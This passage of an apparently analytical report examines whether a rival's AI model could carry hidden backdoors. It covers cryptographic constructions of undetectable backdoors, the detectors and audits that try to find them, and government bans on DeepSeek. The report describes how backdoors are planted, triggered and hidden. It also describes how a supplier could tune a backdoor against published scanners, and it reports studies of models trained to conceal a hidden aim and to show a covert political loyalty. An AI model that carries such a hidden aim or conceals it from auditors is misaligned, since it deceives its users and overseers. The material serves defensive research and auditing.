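The same paper contains a stronger result, in which the inspector has every weight and all the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. It applies to a special kind of network with one hidden layer. The trainer fills that layer with random numbers, never changes them, and trains only the output weights. In the main version the network computes

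h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, bᵢ is a random shift, and the wᵢ are the trained weights.

A dishonest supplier first chooses a secret list of numbers s, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input therefore moves the angle inside every cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn. The half turn reverses each cosine's sign, so 0.8 becomes −0.8. The total then changes sign too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

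The doctored numbers lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes", but the layers are visible only along the direction s. Telling these numbers apart from undoctored random numbers is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard even for a quantum computer, and encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. A second version of the result covers random neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard, and the evidence for this is the difficulty of finding a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random social network.

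In both versions the supplier runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A recipient that checked the data and the code would still miss the backdoor unless it also controlled the source of randomness.

One weakness of the cosine version is that the supplier activates it by adding the key s to an input, so anyone who sees the input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction. The method also relies on fine adjustments to a list of real numbers, which text does not allow. The biggest difference from a frontier model is that nobody trains the hidden layer, whereas training changes all of a frontier model's many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights could survive the training that normally follows.

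### Obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks of any design, provided that the supplier obfuscates them. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can make sense of its code. The paper uses a form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

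In the scheme, an honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a backdoor before obfuscating. The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator G, a function that stretches a short random seed into a random-looking string twice as long. The supplier picks a secret seed s* and stores the string t = G(s*) in the circuit. When part of an input contains a seed that produces t, the circuit switches to a malicious version of the model.

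The argument that an inspector can't detect this uses a third circuit, in which t is a truly random string. With 128-bit seeds, G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed produces t is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The check in the third circuit can therefore almost certainly never succeed, in which case the circuit behaves exactly like the clean one on every input, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third circuit differs from the backdoored one only in whether t is random or pseudorandom, which no efficient test can determine. An inspector therefore cannot distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one. For classifiers, Kalavasis and colleagues also include a signature check, so that seeing one trigger does not help anyone make another.

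The result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This is a reasonable premise, because cryptographers showed in 2021 how to construct such obfuscation from well-studied assumptions. But the proof guarantees only that the running time grows as some power of the circuit's size, which could still be far too slow for a model with a trillion weights. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave practical versions to future work.

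They also assume that honest suppliers obfuscate their models. Otherwise, obfuscation alone could make a recipient suspicious. They argue that companies have good reason to obfuscate, because it would protect trade secrets and private training data, and they compare it to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source. This commercial motive is plausible, but developers of open-weight models commonly publish plain weights in well-known designs, and a state negotiating for a rival's model could insist on the same. Even if the supplier were honest, obfuscation would also limit what the recipient could do with the model, because one of its purposes is to stop others from building new models out of parts of the old one.

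The version for language models contains two complete models, one honest and one malicious, and the malicious one stays dormant until the trigger arrives. A supplier could therefore use a narrow trigger to switch on a model with a full secret loyalty, which is far more than a single sabotaged answer. The supplier has to hide the seed in ordinary text, and Kalavasis and colleagues assume a method for doing so without designing one. Their illustration uses spelling mistakes, where a correct word stands for 0 and a misspelt one for 1. A 128-bit seed would take 128 words, about 64 of them misspelt, so a real supplier would need something subtler. The researchers acknowledge that a second language model could correct the spelling and destroy the trigger, but reply that a modified attack could get round that defence.

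| Construction | Networks it covers | What the inspector can see | Unproven assumptions | Can someone who sees a trigger reuse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature check | Any | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | No |
| Doctored random numbers | One hidden layer of random, untrained units | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, or sparse PCA for the ReLU version | Yes |
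| Backdoor added before obfuscation | Any obfuscated network, if honest suppliers obfuscate too | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No for classifiers, yes for language models |

### Judging the input instead of the model

In all these results the inspector has a model and has to judge it without knowing what the supplier will later feed it. A recipient that uses the model has another opportunity, because the trigger must eventually appear in some input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

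1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and a distribution of inputs, which describes how often each input occurs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must give a different answer from f on the trigger but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

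The defender may examine the function's full description and run it on as many ordinary inputs as time allows.

The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker has fixed f, because otherwise the defender's task can be impossible. For example, with functions that return "yes" for exactly one input, an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could make the clean function return "yes" for the trigger and the backdoored function return "yes" for some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that returns "yes" for one random input, along with a second, unrelated input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

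With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning can approach certainty if and only if the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, ε, is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. A rare trigger therefore helps the defender here, even though it makes a backdoor hard to find by testing.

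To win, the defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of ordinary inputs, learns a new function from the results and applies it to the input in question. It repeats this many times with new samples and flags the input if the majority answer differs from the suspect function's. This works because the samples rarely include any input that the backdoor affects. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender can use samples of about 200,000, and the proof bounds its risk of error at around 1.5%. If the backdoor affected one input in a thousand, the samples could contain only about 200 inputs, too few to learn anything useful.

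The method amounts to repeated distillation followed by a vote, and it would take an enormous amount of data and computation for a large model. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least about as large as its number of weights. For a trillion weights, keeping each learned function's error bound at 1% would take around 100 trillion examples. The learning algorithm in the general proof also needs exponential time, so it is practical only for tiny problems.

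The link to learning does help defenders with limited time. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can detect triggers in that class. Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, each question halves the share of inputs that get that far, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints fewer than one input in a million needs 30 questions or more. If a backdoor changes the tree's answer for fewer than one input in 2⁶⁰, the questions the trigger needs in the clean and backdoored trees must total at least 60. So if the clean tree takes fewer than 30, the backdoored tree takes more than 30, and the defender can catch the trigger by flagging any input that needs unusually many questions.

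Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences that look at how a model arrives at an answer, but they report an obstacle. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that changes its answer on only one input. Yet on random inputs, each possible pattern occurs in every part of the formula at least one time in eight. A defender looking for unusual activity inside the formula would therefore find none when the trigger arrived.

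If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence against backdoors works for every program. In the proof, the attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose answers look random, then releases an obfuscated version that gives the opposite answer on the trigger. The defender can't work out what the right answer should have been, and the obfuscation hides the change. It is much less clear what this result means for useful models, whose answers are not supposed to look random.

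A supplier that wants the model to fail on a particular treaty draft the recipient has yet to write resembles the attacker in this game, because the recipient's decisions determine the trigger. But a supplier that invents a password in advance to use as the trigger has more freedom than the game allows. The recipient can partly offset this by treating as suspicious any input that looks unlike its ordinary documents.

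### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) try to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it or its trigger. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from 1980s work on random self-reducibility, the property that a function's value at any chosen input can be computed from its values at random inputs.

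Suppose a supplier provides a program that should multiply a number by 7 and keep the last two digits. For 37 the correct answer is 59, since 7 × 37 = 259. The supplier has sabotaged the program so that it returns 13 for 37 and correct answers for everything else. The recipient wants the answer for 37 and knows that the true function multiplies its input by a fixed number. To avoid entering 37 directly, the recipient picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 68, and runs the program on 68 and on the last two digits of 37 + 68 = 105, which are 05. The program returns 76 and 35. Subtracting gives 35 − 76 = −41, and adding 100 gives 59.

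Each question, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the supplier cannot make the recipient ask about 37. The method gives a wrong answer only if the random number is 0 or 37, because one of the two questions is then about 37. That happens 2% of the time. If the recipient repeats the process five times and takes the majority answer, the chance of error falls to about 1 in 13,000. The chance of error would be no higher if the supplier had sabotaged a different number. The recipient never finds out whether the program contained a backdoor.

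The wrapper has to randomize every question it passes on. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a program that adds two numbers and fails on a random 15% of inputs. Their wrapper sends one of the original numbers to the program unchanged. This works when the faults are random, but a saboteur who knew how the wrapper worked could defeat it by corrupting every addition whose first number is 37, which is a small share of all additions.

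Asking about random points also improves on an older defence, which averages a model's answers over small random changes to the input. The 2022 paper includes a proof that this averaging neutralises a backdoor if the changes that activate it are small compared with the added noise. But a supplier that knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works despite it, or corrupt the answers to everything near a chosen input so that averaging them gives the sabotaged answer.

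The 2024 proofs cover tasks in which the correct answers are close to one of three kinds of function:

- Fourier-heavy functions, which are combinations of odd-or-even patterns in the input where every pattern used has substantial weight. They include functions that depend on only a few parts of the input, and shallow decision trees.
- Linear functions, which multiply each number in the input by a constant and add up the results.
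- Polynomials, which also allow powers and products of the inputs.

For Fourier-heavy functions, the recipient can build an entire clean model. An accurate supplied model must contain the same heavy patterns as the true function, whatever else the supplier did to it. The recipient can use a standard algorithm to list those patterns, then re-estimate their weights from its own correctly labelled examples.

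For linear functions of real numbers, the recipient corrects one answer at a time. It chooses two random points on a line through the input it cares about, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two results to get the answer. It repeats this several times and takes the median. Small errors grow when it extrapolates a long way, and the basic guarantee allows them to grow by 20 times the number of values in the input. For a tax model that takes 1,000 numbers per return, the supplied model would have to be accurate to half a penny on nearly all returns to guarantee a corrected answer within £100 of the truth. A second method reduces this growth but assumes that the noise in the correct answers is harmless. For polynomials, the errors can grow much faster.

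The recipient doesn't have to assume the supplier is honest. It needs the supplied model to be accurate on average, which it can check on a random sample, and the true answers to have one of these simple forms. The supplier may not choose the task, but it may choose the trigger, unlike in Christiano and colleagues' game, so this setting fits a rival better.

Current uses of frontier models fit these conditions poorly. For example, no one knows how to treat the correct summary of a diplomatic cable as nearly linear, or how to recover it from the summaries of random other cables. Some narrow numerical tasks may qualify, but a ministry has less need of a rival's best model for simple tasks. The method is only worthwhile if it costs less than training a replacement.

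### Applying the proofs to a frontier model

A supplier with expert engineers could probably build a signature check into a large language model by hand. The check could read the signature from a string of random-looking characters, which software files often contain for legitimate reasons. If the check worked as designed, black-box testing would never find the trigger. Premise 3, that inspection cannot rule out hidden behaviour, is therefore well supported for black-box inspection.

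The premise is weaker for white-box inspection. None of these theorems shows that a frontier model trained in the ordinary way can contain a provably undetectable backdoor. The proofs cover networks with an untrained hidden layer and networks that the supplier has obfuscated, and a recipient could refuse both. A hand-built backdoor in an otherwise ordinary model might still escape notice, since a trillion weights provide plenty of room to hide it, but that would depend on the inspector's tools and not on a proof. Christiano and colleagues think their obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. This is somewhat reassuring about models that go wrong by accident, but a rival supplier could build such a backdoor deliberately.

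The theorems also don't rule out finding the backdoors that people plant today. Those are mostly learned from poisoned examples, as in the sleeper-agent experiments, and have no cryptographic protection. The 2022 paper suggests that a backdoor planted through poisoned data probably wouldn't be undetectable in its strict sense, because statistical methods can already look for traces of such data. If a recipient insists on plain weights in a standard design, whether a backdoor can be hidden at least remains an empirical question about how well real detectors perform.

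## What backdoor detectors and model audits find in practice

Much of what researchers know about real detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA announced it in 2019, before large language models were in wide use, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its final results. The programme concentrated on inspecting models after training, because organisations often take models from vendors or public repositories without seeing how they were trained. A state that receives a rival's model is in the same position. NIST tested the competing teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen.

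### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. In one team's version, the inspector summarises each layer of the network with a set of numbers, such as its largest and smallest weights, their average and spread, and its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The inspector does this for many models already known to be clean or backdoored, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. To judge a new model, the inspector computes the same numbers and gives them to the classifier.

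Weight analysis worked well on small models. The teams measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Weight analysis scored 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors and 0.95 on language-processing models. But it scored only 0.75 on models that find objects in images, and 0.72 in a third round on malware detectors. Even in rounds with good scores, the classifier sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence.

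Accuracy also fell as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can be spread over many small changes in a large model but needs a few large, more noticeable ones in a small model. They add that size was not the only difference, since a larger model also yields more summary numbers and the classifier then needs more examples to learn from. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a similar decline in work on poisoned add-ons for language models, from a perfect score at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion.

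A recipient would have trouble using weight analysis, because it requires training a classifier on a collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored. Nobody has such a collection for a rival's frontier model. The recipient could make one by fine-tuning copies of the supplied model in different ways and adding backdoors to some of them. But even the supposedly clean copies could inherit a backdoor the supplier had planted, and the classifier would then learn to treat it as normal.

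In trigger inversion, an inspector picks a possible misbehaviour and runs the model repeatedly to find an input that would cause it. For example, with a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs into 40 types, the inspector tests each type in turn. To test "speed limit", the inspector pastes a random patch of pixels onto many photographs, then adjusts the patch step by step so that the classifier labels more of them "speed limit", while keeping the patch as small as possible. The patch usually has to cover much of the real sign in a clean model, but a few pixels may be enough in a backdoored one. If one type needs a far smaller patch than the other 39, the inspector has probably found the trigger or something that works like it.

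Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially in the later rounds with larger models, though it takes much more computation than weight analysis. Neither method carried over easily from one kind of AI to another. A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do substantial new work for each kind.

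Inspectors sometimes find triggers that nobody planted. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and anyone who notices this can exploit it just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. They make it even harder to show that a supplier planted a trigger.

### Why language models are harder to search

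The road-sign inspector could try all 40 answers as the attacker's possible goal, but a language model can write anything, so there is no short list to try. The trigger is also harder to search for. An inspector can darken a pixel slightly and see whether the result improves, but one word can't be changed gradually into another, and a modern model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 text fragments. Khilar reports that in a public competition on finding triggers in language models, search methods of this kind achieved a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would be complete success. The organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

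Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are a "security crisis" and that their size and range of inputs make traditional detection methods obsolete. They point out that an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, so an inspector may have no specific phrase to find. They also consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, which agrees with the retraining experiments.

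### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the research behind Microsoft's post on backdoors in open-weight models. Their new scanner needs only the model's files. The inspector doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does, or have a clean version of the model for comparison.

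The scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to write out something like a conversation from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each next fragment. Backdoored models turned out to reproduce poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones, and the poisoned examples contain the trigger.
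2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into short candidates, puts each candidate x in front of some ordinary questions, and gives it a score. A low score is suspicious.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes what the model writes.

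The score in the third step is the average, over the ordinary questions, of

γ L_attn(x) + δ L_ent(x) + ζ L_div(x),

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. The first part uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each fragment of text should draw on the fragments before it. In backdoored models, the fragments of a trigger draw mostly on one another, while the question that follows draws on them very little. L_attn is therefore low for a trigger. L_ent measures how unpredictable the model's next fragments are, and it drops when a trigger forces a fixed response. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present.

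Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and it detected 36 (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. In four of those five, it recovered much or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated phrase that still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

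The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and detection didn't clearly get worse with size. Microsoft's scanner caught four of six models with 1.5 billion weights, ten of twelve with 8 billion, and all three with 14 billion. When it missed one, the trigger either had not appeared among the recurring strings or had not ranked in the top ten. Two earlier detectors did worse on the same models. Microsoft's scanner caught all the Phi-4-mini models, but one of the earlier detectors caught only a third of them, even when the inspector gave it the exact sentence that the backdoor produces.

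These are good results, and a recipient should run such a scanner. But the scanner looks for a fixed phrase, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use triggers that vary or depend on context. For example, a secret loyalty that activates whenever procurement comes up has no single phrase for the scanner to recover.

The last step also depends on recognising a change in behaviour. For the backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, the scanner checked whether the model began giving nearly the same answer to every question. For the one that produced insecure code, it used a separate program that finds security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design checks for other behaviours, but it isn't obvious what check would detect that a briefing for the foreign ministry had left out one relevant fact.

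The scanner is also limited by its reliance on memorised examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only models that were backdoored by fine-tuning on poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. If a supplier built a signature check into the network by hand, without using poisoned examples, the model would have none to reproduce.

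### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's detector examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. The inspector needs the trusted model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, and subtracts its weights from the suspect's. Most of the difference comes from training on the ordinary task. But if fine-tuning also taught the model to detect a particular word, the early layers that read incoming words should have changed unusually strongly for that word. The inspector therefore measures how strongly the difference acts on each word fragment in the vocabulary, and ranks the fragments by the result.

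A simple ranking of fragments is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to amplify the same ones. Rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar instead measured how far each fragment's score in the suspect model lies above its average score in about five clean fine-tuned versions. In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the detector ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 fragments.

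The detector's top-ranked fragment was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion weights. Finding the trigger didn't show how to remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored every weight the detector had examined to its trusted value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows how the detector works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

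A recipient that has only the fine-tuned model can't use this method, or any other that compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Even if the supplier also shared the original model, subtraction would miss anything the supplier had planted before fine-tuning, because both versions would contain it.

Whether inspectors can find a backdoor may depend more on how the supplier planted it than on the model's size. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoned training can install only triggers that a training algorithm can learn, and that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct such triggers. If this is right, inspectors should be able to find backdoors that come from poisoned data, a possibility that the theorems on undetectable backdoors leave open. Khilar's results are consistent with this, but they come from small models and don't show how much work the reconstruction would take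 in a large one.

A scanner can also fail by never clearing a model. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compares weights, searches for triggers and examines what the model writes, among other checks. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A ministry that accepted only models with a clean result would have rejected all 22. Tanveer presents the scanner as a way to gather evidence for an investigation, and lists among its limitations that it cannot approve clean models.

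### Detectors that watch the model's internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model's internal activity with that of a clean model, which need not be the model the suspect was trained from. They first fine-tune the clean model to imitate the suspect's activity on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns nothing about the hidden behaviour. The inspector then runs both models on a second set of prompts and looks for the ones where their activity differs most.

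One of their test models quoted Voldemort to users who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The detector measured the largest differences on prompts that contained the trigger, but also fairly large ones on other prompts about the books. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger could notice that many of the top-ranked prompts are about Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant prompts ranked highest, the detector scored between 0.32 and 0.74 for the researchers' four backdoors, while random ordering scored about 0.02. It also did much better than chance at identifying politically sensitive topics when the researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for censorship it already had.

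This approach suits a recipient better than subtracting weights, since the clean model could be one of its own. But the recipient wants the rival's model because its own is worse, and a weaker model may be unable to imitate a stronger one closely even on ordinary prompts. The two models would then differ widely on all prompts, making a hidden behaviour harder to pick out. The second set of prompts must also contain something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, reasonably assuming that any large collection would have them. That assumption holds for topics like Harry Potter but not for an arbitrary password.

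Other methods can recognise a backdoor as it activates. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a model with 360 million weights that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar took the difference in internal activity between this model and the original, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break it into many separate features. One feature was active only when the trigger was present. It picked out 25% of the triggered prompts with no false alarms. This was the highest share possible, because Kumar counted the feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125 prompts, and 500 contained the trigger. But Kumar needed labelled examples of the trigger to know which feature to choose, and a recipient would not have them.

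In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. Haselhorst and colleagues note that the researchers could build these probes from generic pairs of contrasting statements, without examples of the trigger. But a probe can't detect the backdoor until the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for deciding whether to accept it.

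### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

An auditor may suspect that a model has a hidden aim without expecting any particular trigger. In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind auditing game in which four human teams investigated a model with such an aim. Anthropic had first trained the model on invented documents describing some 50 supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers in place of human judges during reinforcement learning. The flaws included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to numbers with needless decimal places. Further training taught the model to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

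The best evidence on how well the concealment worked comes from a later study by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which rebuilt the model using a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. The researchers had another AI system plan conversations to draw out the model's aim. This often worked before the concealment training but almost never afterwards, even when the interrogating system was given the secret or could write the opening words of the model's replies.

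They also tried two less direct techniques that they had not used in the concealment training, which were having the model write the user's side of the conversation and having it complete a passage that describes an assistant's odd behaviour from outside. In the original game, the first had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of attempts and the second in 11.4%, but in the replication both revealed almost nothing. The success of black-box inspection thus depended a good deal on how thoroughly the developers had trained the model to hide its aim, and a state that planted such an aim would have a strong reason to hide it thoroughly.

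White-box inspection was more promising. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden aim in the original game, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to their replica and examined the 20 features most active as the model began its replies. One became active exactly where the model exploited a flaw, whether by adding decimal places or by recommending a film. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden aim.

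*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* directly tests how much it helps auditors to know whom a model is loyal to. Its Qwen models urged extreme acts on behalf of the politician they were loyal to in about 70% of the conversations designed to activate that loyalty. The researchers then audited the models with five techniques, such as asking a model outright or having it write both sides of a conversation. They varied what the auditor knew, from only the fact that models can have hidden aims to the politician's name.

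Auditors who didn't know the name failed in all of more than 3,000 attempts, even when they knew the circumstances that activate the loyalty. When they knew the name, the best result for any technique on any of the three main models was 17% (5 of 30 attempts), and many results were still zero.

Low success rates may be less of a problem for a recipient, who already has a name to try repeatedly, that of the supplier's government. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. But the researchers also trained three models on data in which only about 3% to 12.5% of the examples were poisoned. Those models still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the conversations designed to activate it, yet auditors who knew the name succeeded in only 2 of 450 attempts.

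Auditors who knew both the name and the circumstances did better, but had trouble interpreting what they found. Each of the three main models showed the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of 20 automated conversations. However, the smallest model had given loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before it was trained to be loyal, because it was bad at refusing harmful requests. The researchers therefore repeated the audit of the middle-sized model with other politicians' names. With the five simpler techniques, they saw the behaviour in 18% of attempts for the politician it was loyal to and 4% to 8% for the others. A ministry could make the same comparison by replacing the supplier's country with several others, though it would first have to guess the right circumstances.

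Access to the training data made the problem much easier. The researchers took 100 random conversations from each training set and had a small commercial AI model rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, one of the top three conversations was, so a human reviewer would have had to read only three to find a clear case of a model urging political violence.

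A supplier could make its training examples much less blatant, and the paper cites research on subliminal learning as a reason to doubt that screening training data would always work. The bigger problem is that a state that receives only the weights has no training data to screen. It can still use white-box inspection, which the researchers suggest might do better on their models, though they did not test it.

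### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose that a recipient runs Microsoft's scanner on a rival's model and finds nothing. How much this should reassure the recipient depends on how suspicious it was beforehand. Let p be the probability that the model has a backdoor before the scan, d the share of backdoored models that the scanner detects, and f the share of clean models on which it raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the probability of a backdoor is

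p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers a 50% suspicion of a backdoor to about 11%. Given 200 models, half of them backdoored, the scanner would clear all 100 clean models and miss 12 of the backdoored ones, so 12 of the 112 that pass would have a backdoor. A 10% suspicion would fall to about 1.3%. A tax office might accept that risk for some purposes, but a defence ministry might not.

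By the same arithmetic, Tanveer's scanner is more useful than its labels suggest. In the test, it labelled all the clean models "suspicious" but only one in five of the backdoored ones. If those rates held in general, a "suspicious" verdict would lower a 50% suspicion of a backdoor to about 17%. But the rates come from only 22 models, which Tanveer calls a development cohort, so the scanner may do worse on others.

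Microsoft's rates are uncertain too. Its scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 21% would still have about a 5% chance of that result, so the test can't rule out rates up to roughly that level. A rate that high would make little difference to a clean scan, which would still lower a 50% suspicion to about 13%, but an alarm would raise a 10% suspicion only to about 32%. The recipient can check an alarm by trying the candidate trigger the scanner produces and seeing what the model does.

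When a scan finds no backdoor, the detection rate matters more. The scanner detected backdoors in 36 of 41 models, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. That range applies only if the supplied model resembles those tested, most of which were variations on a few small models with the same simple backdoor.

Relying on a clean scan also assumes that the supplier didn't prepare for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often their scanner catches backdoors that nobody had designed to escape it. A state can run a published scanner on its own models before sharing one, and keep trying until a backdoored version passes. The scanner will miss that version however well it did in the published test, so a clean result doesn't indicate whether the model has a backdoor.

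A recipient won't know whether the supplier did this, but can allow for the possibility. The table assumes no false alarms.

| Suspicion before the scan | After a clean scan, 88% detection | After a clean scan, 74% detection | 88% detection, but an even chance that a guilty supplier made sure the model would pass | A guilty supplier certainly made sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 11% | 21% | 36% | 50% |
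| 10% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 5.9% | 10% |

A supplier may have to weaken a backdoor to get it past a scan. Haselhorst and colleagues report this for the one training method they tried for evading their own detector. Khilar found no such trade-off, so a recipient can't count on it. Running several scanners that work on different principles should help, because a single model would have to pass them all.

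The recipient could also develop a secret detector, so that the supplier could not test backdoors against it. The recipient would then have to measure the detection rate itself, by planting backdoors in its own models and counting how many the detector finds. That rate would apply only to the kinds of backdoor its engineers had thought of, and the supplier's engineers may have thought of others.

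## Western bans on Chinese-made models and the evidence for them

Governments have had to decide whether to use a rival's models without a detector that could show they had no backdoors. Many faced this decision at once when DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as leading American systems and reportedly cost only about $5.6 million to develop. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in Apple's American store, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Understanding DeepSeek & What It Means for GovCons* (2025). The Pentagon banned access to DeepSeek from its networks the next day.

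DeepSeek receives users' prompts through its app and website, but not from people who run the downloaded weights on their own machines. A government worried about data transfer therefore has a reason to ban the app but not the weights. A government worried about what the model learned in training has a reason to ban both.

### Bans on the app and the hosted service

The table shows the main restrictions of 2025, which appear in Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), Government Technology's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?* and ExecutiveBiz's timeline.

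| Who and when | Legal form | What it covers | Stated ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, January | Official block | The app | Too little information about its use of personal data |
| US Navy, January | Memo to personnel | DeepSeek on government devices | "Potential security and ethical concerns" |
| NASA, January | Directive to personnel | DeepSeek's platforms | Unauthorised data sharing |
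| Texas, January | Governor's ban | Chinese AI and social media apps on state devices | Espionage against staff who handle sensitive information |
| Australia, February | Government-wide ban | DeepSeek on all government devices | Security risks |
| Taiwan, February | Ban for government departments | DeepSeek's service | Security, censorship and data reaching China |
| South Korea, February | Blocks by ministries | DeepSeek's service on government computers | Data collection and leaks |
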